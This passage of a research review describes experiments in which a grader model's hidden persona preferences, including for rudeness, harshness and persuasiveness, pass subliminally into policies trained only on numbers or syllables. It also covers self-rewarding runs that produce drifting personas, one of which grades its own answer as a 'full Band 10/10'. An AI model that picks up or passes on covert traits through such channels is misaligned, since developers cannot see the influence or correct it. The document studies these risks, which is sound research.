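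Absorption, the correlation between d and k, can be measured before training. Averaged over several versions of each grader, it correlated with S at 0.49 across 35 settings, but it was a poor guide to individual cases. The setting with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer. A rule based on absorption was 57% accurate at predicting which settings would show an effect, compared with 61% for always predicting no effect.

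The grader's preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the total effect that its persona or fine-tuning had on the scores. It could still matter because it changed how lists ranked within a group. In two settings, the researchers replaced each group's scores with fixed values that kept only the ranking, and the transfer hardly changed.

Transfer rarely changed the policy's answers. When the researchers sampled answers to questions that asked the policy to choose between the two animals, its choices shifted in two of 12 settings, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One reason may be that a direct answer usually begins with a capitalized word such as "Sloth", and training sometimes changed the probability of "sloth" in the middle of a sentence without raising that of the capitalized form.

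### Love, hate and the animal's name

When a grader's persona loves elephants, the word "elephants" seems to matter more than the love. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate", graders kept most of their preferences about the size of numbers. In six settings, they also trained policies with graders whose prompts said they loved an animal, hated it or had only read about it. The policy moved towards the named animal in five settings with love, three with hate and two with the neutral sentence. In one setting, Qwen moved at least as far towards otters with the grader that hated them (0.053) as with the grader that loved them (0.038).

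Another test named both animals in every prompt. One grader was told, for example, "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other was told the reverse. The difference between the two graders' scores fell to a fifth or less of its former size. The remaining transfer averaged 0.018 across two settings, which could be chance. A developer who reads a grader's persona prompt may therefore misjudge even the direction of its hidden influence.

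### Removing the difference between graders

To check that the graders' preferences caused the effect, Kim and Choi scored every list with both graders and divided the reward into two parts:

reward = c + α × s

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half of the policy's own grader's score minus the other's. With α = 1, the reward is the original one. With α = 0, both policies in a pair receive the same reward, so the graders' different preferences can no longer affect training.

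The researchers tried this in two settings with sloths and lemurs, using eight pairs of runs in each. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 with fine-tuned graders and syllables, and from 0.089 to 0.004 with prompted graders and numbers. Both drops were significant, and the policies changed about as much overall as before. The preference had come from the small part of the reward that was not shared, although the shared part had driven most of the training.

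With α = 0, only chance can make paired policies diverge, so a value near zero is expected. The test is useful mainly because it rules out random sampling as the source of the original difference. Doubling the graders' difference (α = 2) raised S in one setting and lowered it in the other, but neither change was significant.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive graders

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits a developer would not want. They prompted one grader to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired grader to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only syllables or numbers. Kim and Choi then measured the probability each policy assigned to descriptions of itself, such as "I am harsh" compared with "I am gentle".

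The table shows the effect after 80 steps, measured as the average S divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of runs. A positive number means the policy moved towards the first trait, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Policy and text | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syllables | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
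| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51* |
| Qwen, syllables | 0.20 | 0.95* | 0.42* |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57* | 0.62* | −0.41* |

Four of the six significant results match the grader's persona, and two go in the opposite direction. In the numbers setting, a grader with a rudeness-loving persona left Qwen describing itself as more polite than its pair. Kim and Choi propose screening graders by measuring absorption before training, and low absorption did correctly identify three Llama settings without transfer. But absorption was positive in the two reversed settings, so this screening would have predicted the wrong final direction.

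The numbers in the table measure how consistent the effect is across runs, not how large it is. Even 0.95 corresponds to a tiny change in behaviour. The researchers also used the probabilities to work out which description each policy would choose. These choices moved with the grader in three settings, by at most one percentage point. The researchers did not test whether the policies were ruder or harsher to users. They also don't report a version with a grader that hates rudeness, so the word "rude" may have mattered more than the grader's attitude, as with the animals.

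### Graders from other models

The hidden preference did not detectably pass from one model family to the other. When Qwen graded Llama or Llama graded Qwen, none of the 46 settings showed a significant effect, and the average S fell to about 0.002. None of the 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter graders showed a significant effect either, even when the grader came from the policy's own family. These graders also scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists from those the policy's own base model favoured.

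Many developers use a larger grader or one from another family, which makes this channel less worrying for them. It is more relevant when a model grades its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and in Ye and Benton's experiment with short stories.

The reward also differed from ordinary grading. For prompted graders, the part of the score the two graders shared was almost identical to the policy's own probability for the list, so training mostly rewarded typical text. A grader that writes a score from 1 to 10 would round away many of the tiny differences that carried the preference. Training code that reads the probabilities behind each rating, as in *Judging the Judges*, might preserve more of them.

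Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, compared probability-based grading with stated choices. Qwen2.5-7B wrote lists of numbers, and a copy told to love an animal graded them. When the labels came from how much the animal prompt raised each list's probability, DPO moved the policy towards cats and lions but hardly towards pandas. (The drifted preference labels in the study by Ding and colleagues had a more visible effect, but they concerned the content of the answers.)

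The researchers then asked the prompted grader to name the list it preferred. They trained one policy on these choices and another on the reversed choices. The first policy favoured the animal more than the second in 0% of test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness to hidden preferences. But if the grader's preference had no effect, the figure should be about 50%, so 0% is a large difference in the wrong direction. The test questions were variants of a single question, so chance variation in training could have affected nearly all of them at once.

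Written scores can change how a model describes itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B answer questions that were mostly about itself and rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. GRPO used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and saw the same questions in the same order, but they ended with different personas. Some claimed human feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and it did not compare graders with different personas. Because the runs varied so much, such a comparison would need many runs for each persona.
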